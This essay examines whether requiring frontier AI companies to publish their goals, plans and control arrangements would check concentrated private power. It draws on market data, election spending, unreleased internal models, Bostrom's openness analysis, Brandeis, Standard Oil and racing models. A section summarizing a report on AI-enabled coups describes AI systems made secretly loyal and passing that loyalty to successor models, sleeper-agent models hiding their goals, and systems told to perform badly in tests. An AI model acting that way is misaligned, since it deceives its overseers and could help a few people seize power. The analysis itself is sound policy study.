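# Whether making AI companies publish their goals and strategies could reduce the risks of concentrated private power

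## Concentrated private power in AI and what a company could be made to publish

Concentrated private power is the ability of a few companies, or the few people who control them, to make decisions that affect many others without effective outside checks. In artificial intelligence (AI), this power belongs mainly to frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models, and to the firms that supply them with chips and data centers. Outsiders know little about what these companies intend to do with their systems. One proposed remedy is a law requiring each company to publish its goals, its plans, and who has the final say over both.

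Some of the worry comes from inside the industry. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had come about "almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026). In a January 2026 essay, excerpted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments because they control the data centers and the models, know best how to use both, and in some cases have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of people whom they could manipulate.

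Size alone is weak evidence of harm, though. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, argues that anyone who predicts disaster from concentration still has to explain how influence turns harmful and why the available corrections fail. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a paper on human rights in the European Union, argues that concentrated power is worst where people cannot understand a decision, get it reviewed, bargain over terms, or switch to another provider. Publication could directly help people understand decisions. It could help with the other problems only if someone acted on what they read, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone would.

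The value of disclosure also depends on the kind of power involved. A company can have market power, political influence, or exclusive control of AI systems stronger than anyone else's, and the public would learn something different about each from a published plan. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, treats the centralization of power and the unfair distribution of benefits as a single risk, which is too broad a category for assessing disclosure.

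### Market power

A company has market power when it can set prices and terms because its customers have few alternatives. Few companies lead in AI, although the order among them keeps changing. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests and ranks models, put Anthropic first and OpenAI second on September 4, 2026. Meta was third, and two Chinese companies ranked above Google, which was seventh. By late November, Google had returned to the top three with its Gemini 4 models.

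Standard economics gives a reason to expect few leading AI companies. Training a model costs a large sum F once, and answering each request costs a small amount c, so a company that serves q requests pays an average of F/q + c per request. This average falls as q grows, so the biggest seller can undercut the rest. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, concluded from this and from the scarcity of talent, data and computing power that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly. They expected intense competition among less capable models.

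Three years later, the monopoly has not emerged. The OECD's 2026 brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers offering the best available quality at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a model usually stays among the best for only a few months. Quality-adjusted prices for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. The brief also calls the market "highly oligopolistic" and predicts that the risks to competition will grow. These findings can both be true, since a market can have only a few sellers who still compete hard for customers.

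The concentration is clearer in the specialized chips that train and run the models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little. Epoch AI found that they get almost all of their computing power from cloud companies, with Anthropic relying on Google and Amazon. So the companies with the best models depend on a few cloud companies, some of which are also their rivals and shareholders. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Google, which competes with Anthropic, had committed up to $40 billion more to it in April 2026, $30 billion of which depended on milestones.

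However, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. Others could, in principle, use the remaining capacity to compete.

### Political influence

Leaders of the AI industry put large sums into the 2026 US elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on federal races. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the midterm cycle, according to a tally cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). One network, Leading the Future, campaigns for light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its biggest donors include the venture capitalists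 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The other network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The companies insist that they are independent of these groups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), which also reported that OpenAI's head of global policy had reportedly helped to conceive one of them. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go to elections.

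The money achieved less than its donors hoped. Sledge calculated that the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, including $21.3 million into the fight over one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written New York State's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Bores lost, but this was not a clear victory for Leading the Future, because Public First spent more supporting him than Leading the Future spent opposing him, and the winner also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's largest bet on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost in November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

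That record is evidence of ambition and wealth, but rather weak evidence of control. Elections are only the most visible channel of influence, however. The OECD brief warns that dominant firms could shape regulation through lobbying, and Vipra and Korinek had earlier listed regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees, among the likely results of a concentrated market. Reporters could add up the election spending because super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission. They could not do the same for all the money behind Public First, because some of its donors gave through channels that keep their names private.

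### Exclusive control of stronger systems

When a company sells access to its best model, customers, rivals and researchers can find out what the model can do. They can't do this with a stronger model that the company keeps for internal use. Outsiders know least about this kind of power, which already exists.

In August 2026, Anthropic described a system it called "Model 2" in a risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it "heavily" for coding, generating data, and longer tasks that it carried out on its own. Anthropic had seen a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks and had no plans to release the model. The company added that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never intends to sell, and that this improvement was smaller than an earlier one between two of its models. Model 2 shows that the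 strongest model a company uses can differ from the strongest one it sells, though it does not show that Anthropic was hoarding a far more capable model.

By November the gap seems to have been wider. NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'* relays an Axios report, citing more than two dozen people familiar with internal discussions, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models significantly more capable than their public ones. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

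Some evidence comes from anonymous insiders, and some from OpenAI itself. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, charted the company's progress using log-perplexity. This is the average of −log p over a text held back from training, where p is the probability that the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity emerged below 0.8. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the chart shows a further gap between GPT-6.2, which the public can use, and OpenAI's next internal model.

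A company may hold a model back because it is dangerous, and most employees who favor internal use do so for that reason, but the company holds power over the model whatever its motive. An Anthropic spokesperson conceded part of this, telling Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A 2025 report on AI-enabled coups examines the most extreme possibility, that a few people could use such systems to seize a government.

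### What there is to publish

The idea that companies might be open about some things and closed about others predates the current AI industry. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) divides information about AI development into technical information, such as research papers, data and source code, and strategic information, such as goals, forecasts, timelines and the membership of ethics boards. It draws on a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought openness about strategy was probably beneficial and openness about technique was riskier in the long run. Most disclosure proposals concern strategic information, which has three main parts.

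A company's goals are what it is trying to bring about, including whom it wants its AI to serve. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' interests against a stated purpose, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) quotes as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity." This goal is legally relevant, but it is broad enough to fit almost any plan.

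A company's strategy is how it plans to reach its goals, including where it will put its computing power, which uses it will reserve for itself, and who will get its strongest tools. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the model's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Anthropic's decision to use Model 2 internally and not sell it is another example.

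Control arrangements determine who can make or veto a company's main decisions, through votes, board seats, trusts or contracts. According to *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), an article for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, Mark Zuckerberg holds over 60% of the votes at Meta, so all the other shareholders together cannot outvote him. Control is harder to determine at other companies. Nolan reported in June 2026, before Anthropic listed its shares, that part of Amazon's stake in the company consisted of notes convertible into shares on undisclosed terms.

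Strategic and technical information are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Pachocki's chart shows how far OpenAI has come and how fast it is moving, which makes it strategic on Krakovna's division. Yet frontier companies usually guard such figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, and Pachocki himself wrote that publication "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand." Conversely, Krakovna suggested that a developer could publish the code for a system's objective, which defines what the system optimizes, while withholding the code that does the optimizing. The published code would be technical information, but its main use to the public would be to reveal a goal.

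### Four choices in any disclosure rule

A disclosure rule has to specify what companies must publish, who may read it, who checks it, and what happens if it is false or missing. Companies already make similar choices when they publish voluntarily, and they can give some readers more access than others. Anthropic explains in one of its risk reports that it redacts text that would raise the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive material without a matching public benefit. Technical employees and some external reviewers may read the full version, and the company asks its reviewers to comment on whether the redactions are appropriate.

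The choice of checker matters more for plans than for most facts, because plans are harder to audit. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it could examine a method and a body of evidence. It had no complaint about how the company presented the available evidence, but recommended bigger samples and finer response options in the surveys Anthropic uses to learn how its staff work with its models. A company can state a plan truthfully in March and drop it in April, so the checker would have to keep comparing the plan with the company's conduct, such as its spending on computing power, and would need access to the records.

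Penalties have to cover omissions as well as false statements. If a rule punishes only false statements, a company's safest course is to publish as little as possible, as vaguely as possible. Such writing is usually called boilerplate, standard wording that meets a requirement but tells the reader little.

A legislature that wanted a disclosure rule to cover Model 2 would have to decide whether Anthropic must reveal only that the model exists, or also how far it outperforms the public models and what staff use it for. It would also have to decide whether competitors and foreign governments should learn this along with everyone else. Someone would need access to internal usage records to verify what the company disclosed. The penalty would have to be large enough to matter to a company that investors valued at $965 billion in June 2026.

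People who agree that the power of these companies needs a check disagree about whether a publication requirement is the right one, and there are four main positions. Advocates of publication want frontier AI companies to publish their goals, strategy and control arrangements. Defenders of secrecy would let companies keep their plans private. Supporters of confidential reporting would have companies give the information to a regulator or auditor who must keep it confidential. Advocates of direct limits would restrict what the companies may do, whatever they disclose.

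## The case for publishing goals and plans

Advocates of publication have to explain who would read a company's plans and who could act on them. Publication could help companies whose goals many people share win support, give rivals less reason to race, and give governments and the public more time to prepare. It could also create a record that people can use to hold a company to its stated goals, and make an attempt to gain power harder to hide.

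Much of this reasoning goes back to Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the basis for Krakovna's division between strategic and technical information. Bostrom called openness about an AI project's values, goals and governance "generally welcome," but he discussed this view in only one paragraph and argued from incentives, without historical cases.

### Support for widely shared goals

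Bostrom expected that if AI companies published their goals, those with broadly appealing goals would gain on the others. This would happen even if no company changed its goals, because investors, customers, job applicants and governments would compare the statements and give their money, business, labor and permission to the companies they preferred.

Job applicants may have the most leverage over AI companies. Bostrom noted that AI researchers like to work where they can publish, because publishing builds their reputations. A company that wants the best researchers therefore has a selfish reason to be open about its science. Researchers might be less choosy about a company's goals, which do little for their reputations.

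Published goals help readers compare companies only if the statements differ. A promise to benefit humanity doesn't distinguish one company from another, and companies with unpopular aims have the most reason to be vague. The readers with the most resources to offer AI companies may also want something different from the public. For example, a cloud company deciding which developer gets its chips may care mainly about its return, even if a developer's stated goals are good.

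There is some evidence that the public's goals differ from those of a conscientious company. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a legal essay on the "constitution" that sets out the values Anthropic wants Claude to have, describes a 2023 experiment. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to contribute principles for an AI model. The resulting list overlapped by only about half with Anthropic's own, and it put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. People can discover such differences only if the company's version is public. Discovering them does not seem to have given the public influence, though, since Abiri reports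 that the 79-page constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment.

### Less reason to race

Competition can push a company to skip safety work. If its leaders believe that losing to a rival means losing everything, a month-long safety test may seem too slow. Bostrom argued that openness about goals could ease this pressure. The more competitors expect to gain from another company's success, the less reason they have to work against it or to cut safety work to move faster.

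For published goals to persuade rival AI companies to slow down, only the executives, directors and main investors of a handful of rivals need to read them. But those readers must also believe the goals and accept what they would give up by slowing down. Belief is the weak point, because a company can rewrite a statement of goals whenever it likes. Bostrom himself observed that a reversible policy of openness is not a credible commitment to share the benefits of advanced AI.

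He therefore also wanted stronger ties, such as cross-shareholdings, joint research ventures, pledges to collaborate, and perhaps a neutral third party to monitor progress and help settle disputes. Shareholdings have not stopped the race so far. Google is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, and the two still compete for the top of the rankings. Such ties also have a drawback for anyone worried about concentrated private power, because companies that own parts of each other and agree on a pace are less of a check on each other.

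Publishing plans could speed up the race between AI companies. A company's promise to share the benefits of AI may reassure its rivals, but a plan to reach those benefits sooner probably won't. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) that if a company revealed a large shift of computing power to internal use, rivals might feel compelled to accelerate their own AI research. They suggest publishing only high-level summaries and giving sensitive figures to regulators, or to outsiders who have signed confidentiality agreements.

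### Time to prepare

Bostrom expected outsiders to be better able to influence events or adapt to them if developers were open about what their AI systems can do and when they expect further advances. Governments could plan, and funders could put more money into methods of controlling AI if forecasts showed an urgent need. A company could provide this benefit by disclosing only its plans and capabilities, while keeping its code and algorithms secret.

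Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how much of their internal computing goes to the models that do their AI research, how long those models work without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A steady shift of computing power and staff toward internal use would suggest that a company was automating its research, which could bring further advances sooner than outsiders expect.

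Governments are the most important readers here, but they may not act on what they read. A legislature needs staff who can interpret the figures, the legal power to respond, and enough agreement to use that power before the forecast comes true. Bostrom also described a disagreement about whether the audience should include the general public. Technocrats may worry that a wide debate would produce "more heat than light," and cite the European arguments over genetically modified crops. Advocates of direct democracy may reply that the stakes are too high to leave the decisions to programmers, executives and government insiders.

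### Openness about code and capabilities

Bostrom was much warier of publishing source code and scientific results. If developers all have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so the race tightens. In a tight race, the leader can't pause without risking its lead. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the system works. A company that did this work might lose the lead to a less careful rival. It would face the same problem if the safe version of its system ran a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

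This is awkward, because sharing technical knowledge is also what helps small developers most. A simple model in Bostrom's paper shows why. Suppose building an advanced AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher comes up with any given idea at a rate of r per year. Over y years, a lone researcher has a probability p = 1 − e^(−ry) of finding each idea, and so p^k of finding them all. For a closed group of n researchers who pool their ideas, the probability of finding each idea is q = 1 − e^(−rny). The group is therefore (q/p)^k times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher.

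With r = 0.1, y = 5 and n = 10, q/p is about 2.5, so the group is 2.5 times as likely to succeed if building the AI requires one idea, and about 100 times as likely if it requires five. Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it illustrates how secrecy about research favors large laboratories. He expected a group's chances to grow only roughly in proportion to its size if researchers everywhere could build on shared ideas.

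So he was worried about the kind of openness that would do most to spread capability. Openness about goals does not make the race closer in this way, but it also leaves a leading company's technical advantage intact.

Nick Bostrom writes that openness about capabilities has a "mixed effect." It helps with oversight and adaptation, but in some models it makes the race more dangerous. In the 2017 journal version of *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he favored partial openness, which would let outsiders contribute to safety work and supervise a project's plans and goals. Outsiders would need more than the published plans to supervise them.

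### A record to hold the company to

A published statement lets people compare what a company said with what it later did. Charnock and colleagues argue that disclosures build trust partly because they create a record for testing later claims and practices. Journalists, researchers and the company's own employees can make the comparison, but they usually can't impose a penalty. That takes a regulator, court, board or business partner with a legal or contractual right to do so. Without one, people can only use the record to show that a company changed its position, as OpenAI did on advertising.

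Abiri distinguishes transparency from legitimacy for a similar reason: "Publishing a document does not make its authors accountable to those it governs." Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks it to. But the constitution covers only the company's mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic told *Time* that it would not necessarily train the models it supplies to the US military on the same text.

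The exception mattered within weeks. In February 2026, the Department of Defense demanded access to Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Abiri notes that these limits were contractual and that the constitution played no role. The government labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. But the armed forces kept using Claude in the war on Iran because it was too deeply integrated into their classified systems to remove.

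This is an imperfect test of publication because it shows a company resisting a government, while the theory is about the public restraining a company. Publication also did some good here, because the constitution states that some specialized models don't fully fit it, and Abiri could point to that gap.

### Bids for power

One argument for disclosure comes from Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Past coups needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. The report argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace those people, allowing a small group, or even one person, to seize a government. Two of the dangers it describes would be easy to conceal.

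One is secret loyalty, in which an AI system appears to serve an institution while working for someone else, as a human spy would. Suppose a chief executive replaces the company's engineers with AI systems that follow the executive's orders. The executive tells them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal, and that generation passes the loyalty on to its successors. Eventually the army buys robots that run on these systems, and the executive tells the robots to stage a coup, without any other human needing to know about the scheme.

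Researchers have built "sleeper agents," models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar conceded in 2025 that this kind of deception was basic and easy to discover, and that secretly putting it into a prominent system would be very difficult. But they expected the danger to grow as AI took over AI research, and developers increasingly use internal models for that research.

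The other danger is exclusive access, in which a few people control AI that is far better at weapons design, hacking, persuasion or strategy than anyone else's. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading companies. Executives could restrict access to dangerous abilities for everyone in their company except themselves. They might also hide how good a system was by telling it to perform badly in tests. When the report appeared, no rule required companies to publish what their internal models could do.

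Its section on transparency asks AI companies to share:

- what their systems can do, including models they use only internally;
- who is using the systems, for what, and with how much computing power;
- their model specs, which describe how they train their systems to behave, and how well the systems comply;
- their safeguards against AI-enabled coups;
- their own assessments of the risk of such a coup.

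Ideally, companies would publish all of this. Where publication would endanger national security, help people misuse AI or expose intellectual property, they would publish redacted versions of some documents and give the full information to several trusted groups, including many of their own employees, government officials, legislators from every major party, and expert bodies such as independent auditors. The auditors would need enough access to confirm that the information was accurate and the redactions appropriate. Whistleblowers would need protection, and AI systems would alert outsiders if someone asked for help with a coup.

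A statement of goals would be nearly useless, since anyone planning a coup would publish admirable goals. Records of access and computing use are more promising because employees and auditors can check them, but even these might not expose a model's secret loyalty. To look for one, auditors would want to inspect the model's internal workings, its training data and preferably its training code, and a company could not safely publish these. This is therefore a better argument for revealing strategy and control arrangements than goals, and much of the argument depends on auditors having confidential access.

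A powerful executive could also abolish the safeguards on the way to seizing power. Forethought replies that ending transparency would hurt other powerful people, who could resist, and that many people who might try to seize power are opportunists who would act only if they saw an easy opening. The point about opportunists is more persuasive, because the safeguards could deter them even if a determined attacker could remove those safeguards. Its report does not estimate how many attempts the safeguards would prevent.

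If disclosure led to a government takeover, it could replace a private concentration of power with a public one. This complicates Bostrom's hope that governments would make good use of the time to prepare. He thought openness about capabilities might make nationalization more likely, because a government could see when and where to step in. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear a single government-run project, since no comparable project could check its systems for secret loyalties and it would have less reason to share its best capabilities.

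### Brandeis and the bankers

Americans have tried to restrain powerful companies through publicity before, and the classic argument for it comes from *Other People's Money* (Brandeis, 1913). Louis Brandeis, a lawyer who advised President Woodrow Wilson, wrote that "sunlight is said to be the best of disinfectants" in an attack on the "Money Trust," a small group of investment bankers who controlled how large companies raised capital.

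He wanted every circular, letter and advertisement offering a stock or bond to state, in large type, what the bankers were taking, what the company would receive, and who belonged to the selling syndicate. One banker had defended a fee of $250,000 in cash plus about $2 million in stock by explaining that his firm had to share it with 57 participants. They included the president of a leading local bank, who got $10,000 of stock so that he wouldn't shrug if someone asked him about the investment.

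Brandeis expected investors to refuse to buy if the disclosed commission was unreasonable, so that fees would fall to a fair level without the law having to fix them. He cited nine recent issues in London, worth about $136 million, of which the public had taken only about 10%. The Daily Mail attributed this to suspicion of the underwriters' commissions. This is weak evidence, because money was tight at the time and the newspaper also reported that investors were waiting to buy the same securities at a lower price.

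He was more convincing about how disclosure fails. He argued that merely filing the facts with officials would be almost as ineffective as a food law that let manufacturers file a list of ingredients with a government department instead of printing it on the label. He blamed the failure of an earlier British law partly on this mistake and partly on a provision that let investors waive their right to the information.

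His remedy suited an unusually favorable case, in which the reader was about to make a purchase, a single figure showed how much the banker was taking as middleman, and refusing to buy cost the banker money. Someone deciding whether to buy shares in an AI company is in much the same position, but someone who fears what the company will do to their job or their government has no purchase to refuse.

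Besides publicity, Brandeis wanted to end every source of the bankers' power, including the overlapping boards of directors through which they controlled companies. *The Origins of the FTC* (Winerman, 2003), a history of early American competition policy, describes him as an opponent of bigness itself who saw antitrust law as the key to promoting smaller firms.

### The Bureau of Corporations and Standard Oil

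By the time Brandeis wrote, the federal government had spent ten years investigating big companies and publishing some of the results. Congress created the Bureau of Corporations in February 1903. According to Winerman, the Bureau could compel companies to hand over information, and the president could publicize it or use it to recommend laws. So government investigators wrote the reports, whereas most proposals for AI would have companies describe themselves.

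The Bureau's first report, on the meatpacking industry, went badly. Critics found it dry. President Theodore Roosevelt also had the Bureau share its files with the Justice Department, which was already pursuing the meatpackers. The disclosures damaged the lawsuit, because a court ruled that the individual defendants had in effect been compelled to supply the information and granted them immunity.

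The Bureau did much better with oil. In a *Special Message* (1906) to Congress, Roosevelt reported the Bureau's finding that Standard Oil gained at least $750,000 a year from secret railroad rates, many of them clearly unlawful. The railroads had corrected most of these rates shortly after the Bureau discovered them, and Roosevelt called this proof that its work was effective.

The railroads' corrections were better evidence for investigation than for publicity. Most of them came before Congress received the report, so public anger at its contents can't explain them. The railroads were also facing an investigator with compulsory powers, possible prosecution, and a bill in Congress to regulate their rates. In a letter to James Rudolph Garfield (1906), the head of the Bureau, Roosevelt asked which secret rates were still in place after publication and which cases should go to the Justice Department.

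Standard Oil also profited from rates that were public. Some New England railroads refused to split the charge for a shipment with other lines that carried it part of the way. Roosevelt said this preserved Standard Oil's monopoly and cost consumers $300,000 to $400,000 a year. Exposure could do little about an advantage that was already public. Roosevelt argued that the government needed the power to replace improper rates, and that a lawsuit alone was "an utterly inadequate method."

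Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission that power in the Hepburn Act of 1906. The FTC (2003), which replaced the Bureau in 1915, says the oil report's recommendations became part of the act. This is probably the clearest success for publication, though it worked by persuading legislators who were already considering a bill.

The Bureau's next report went further, charging that "less than a dozen men" controlled the petroleum industry after a deliberate destruction of competition, according to the newspaper account *The Oil Trust Violates Law* (1907). The Bureau held back some of what it had learned. Standard Oil responded to exposure, and *John D. Rockefeller, Standard Oil, and the Rise of Corporate Public Relations* places the company's response to its critics within the early development of public relations.

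Only the lawsuit could change the company's legal structure. The FTC says the Bureau's investigation "facilitated" the prosecution, and in May 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order to dissolve Standard Oil. But shareholders received stock in each successor company, so the same people still owned the industry. Winerman reports that the total value of the stock rose 47% within a year and nearly quadrupled in six. Roosevelt called the remedy a "farce" and complained that consumers were paying more. Time's *The Standard Oil* later described 38 companies that were legally separate but in practice acted as one.

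The credit can't be divided exactly, because the same investigation contributed to the publicity, the new law and the prosecution. Discovery ended most of the secret rates within months, while the lawsuit took years and left ownership unchanged.

Winerman writes that U.S. Steel, which the banker J.P. Morgan had assembled, behaved differently from other trusts, publishing informative annual reports and often opening its records, partly in the hope of avoiding an antitrust suit. In 1905, Roosevelt reached a "gentlemen's agreement" with the company that let it correct problems without court orders. Two years later, during a financial panic, he did not object to its purchase of Tennessee Coal & Iron. The government did not sue U.S. Steel until 1911, under President William Howard Taft, and it based its case partly on that purchase.

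## The case for keeping plans secret

Standard Oil's secret railroad rates were a good target for publicity because many were illegal and the public lost nothing when they ended. A company's plans are usually lawful, and some are valuable only while rivals don't know them. Defenders of secrecy argue that a duty to publish such plans would reduce the reward for investing in them, and that it could make the AI race more dangerous, hurt small companies more than large ones, and help competitors collude. Economists have tested the claims about investment, small companies and collusion on ordinary businesses, mostly by studying the publication of accounts and prices. The claim about the race rests mainly on mathematical models.

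### Copying and the reward for investment

Suppose an AI company chooses hospitals as its next big market and sets aside staff and chips for them a year ahead. If the law makes it publish that decision, a rival with more chips can reach the hospitals first. The rival then gets much of the benefit of a plan the company paid to develop, so other companies have less reason to develop such plans.

Accounting researchers call this loss a proprietary cost. Ronald Dye's *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* (1986) defined proprietary information as information whose disclosure would lower the present value of a company's future cash flows. A classic 1983 paper by the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia explains why good companies keep quiet. If disclosure were free, the companies with the best news would publish it, and investors would think less of those that hadn't. The best of the remaining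 companies would then publish too, and so on, until only the worst stayed silent. Verrecchia showed that a cost of disclosure stops this process partway.

A simplified example shows where voluntary disclosure stops. Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 100, with every value equally common, and each company knows its own value but investors don't. Disclosure costs c. If every company worth less than t stays silent, investors value a silent company at the average, t/2. A company worth exactly t does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c. Companies worth less than 20 therefore stay silent if disclosure costs 10, and those worth less than 60 do if it costs 30.

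So when disclosure is expensive, an AI company's silence about its plans is poor evidence that the plans are bad. In the example with a cost of 30, a mandate would force 60% of companies to pay for disclosure they would rather avoid. Investors would gain nothing overall, because they already value the silent companies correctly on average. But this theory covers only investors deciding what a company is worth. Advocates of publication want to inform people who are asking whether the company will keep its best AI for itself.

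Bostrom traced the argument about investment to the economist Joseph Schumpeter. On this view, monopoly profits harm consumers now but pay for later innovation, so a rule that kept developers from earning such profits could slow AI progress. Bostrom also listed reasons companies would keep investing anyway. Copying takes time and effort, so the originator has a head start even if it hides nothing. Companies also do research partly to stay able to use other people's ideas. And an idea can raise the value of something its originator owns. For example, a mining company that finds a way to extract its hard-to-reach ore can profit even if every other mine copies the method. He concluded that a general rule favoring openness might help or hinder progress, depending on the context and the kind of openness.

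Frontier AI companies' ideas are worth little without computing power, so a rival that reads a plan to train a much larger model can't carry it out without the chips. The need for chips protects the companies that own data centers better than it protects OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of theirs.

Bostrom was discussing code and scientific ideas, and the risk of copying varies widely with the type of strategic information. A company's schedule for computing power or a product launch would be valuable to rivals. A rival gains nothing by copying a company's voting rules, and the public would probably benefit if it copied a good goal.

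Slower investment is also a drawback only for people who want AI to advance faster, and the industry's leaders are no longer sure they want that. As Fudenberg and Koh (2026) recount in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, soon supported the call. A duty to publish plans would be a clumsy way to slow AI down, but executives who want a slowdown have less reason to object that disclosure discourages investment.

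### Racing and what rivals know

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a model to argue that knowing about rivals can be dangerous. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

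A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If another team wins and its AI works, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

µ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, being reckless does little to help a weak team catch up.

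Take two teams with µ = 1.5 and e = 1. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, both teams choose the same safety level s. Reducing safety by a small ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing. It also adds a disaster risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e) = 0.75, and the risk of disaster is 25%.

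If each team knows its own capability c but not its rival's, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e), which is c/2 here, so weaker teams take more risk. The stronger team always wins. With two random teams, the winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap between them, Δ, matters. The weaker team can overtake a leader with safety s only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so its payoff from overtaking is less than s − Δ. Its payoff from staying behind is (1 − e)s. These are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety level as high as Δ/e, capped at complete safety, without giving the weaker team a reason to overtake. The average gap is 0.5, and the risk is about 52%.

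The average combines cases where knowing a rival's capability raises the risk with cases where it lowers it. If the teams' capabilities are 1.2 and 1.1, a leader that knows this chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the risk is 90%. A leader that didn't know its rival's capability would choose 0.6, for a risk of 40%. If the capabilities are 1.4 and 0.4, a leader that knows this can take every precaution, while one that doesn't would run a 30% risk.

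Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of ability (µ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Each team knows only its own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models two teams competing to build AI. In this model, the case for secrecy is strongest when capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins (µ = 4) and enmity between the teams is high. The risk of an AI disaster is then nearly three times as high when the teams know each other's capabilities as when each knows only its own. If capabilities are secret, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. If they are public, the leader cuts safety whenever its rival is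 close, however capable both teams are.

The results look even better for secrecy when teams know nothing, even about their own position, but no secrecy rule could produce that condition. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real researchers were close to it, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. A company that can plot its progress from one model to the next, as OpenAI has done, knows much more about its own position.

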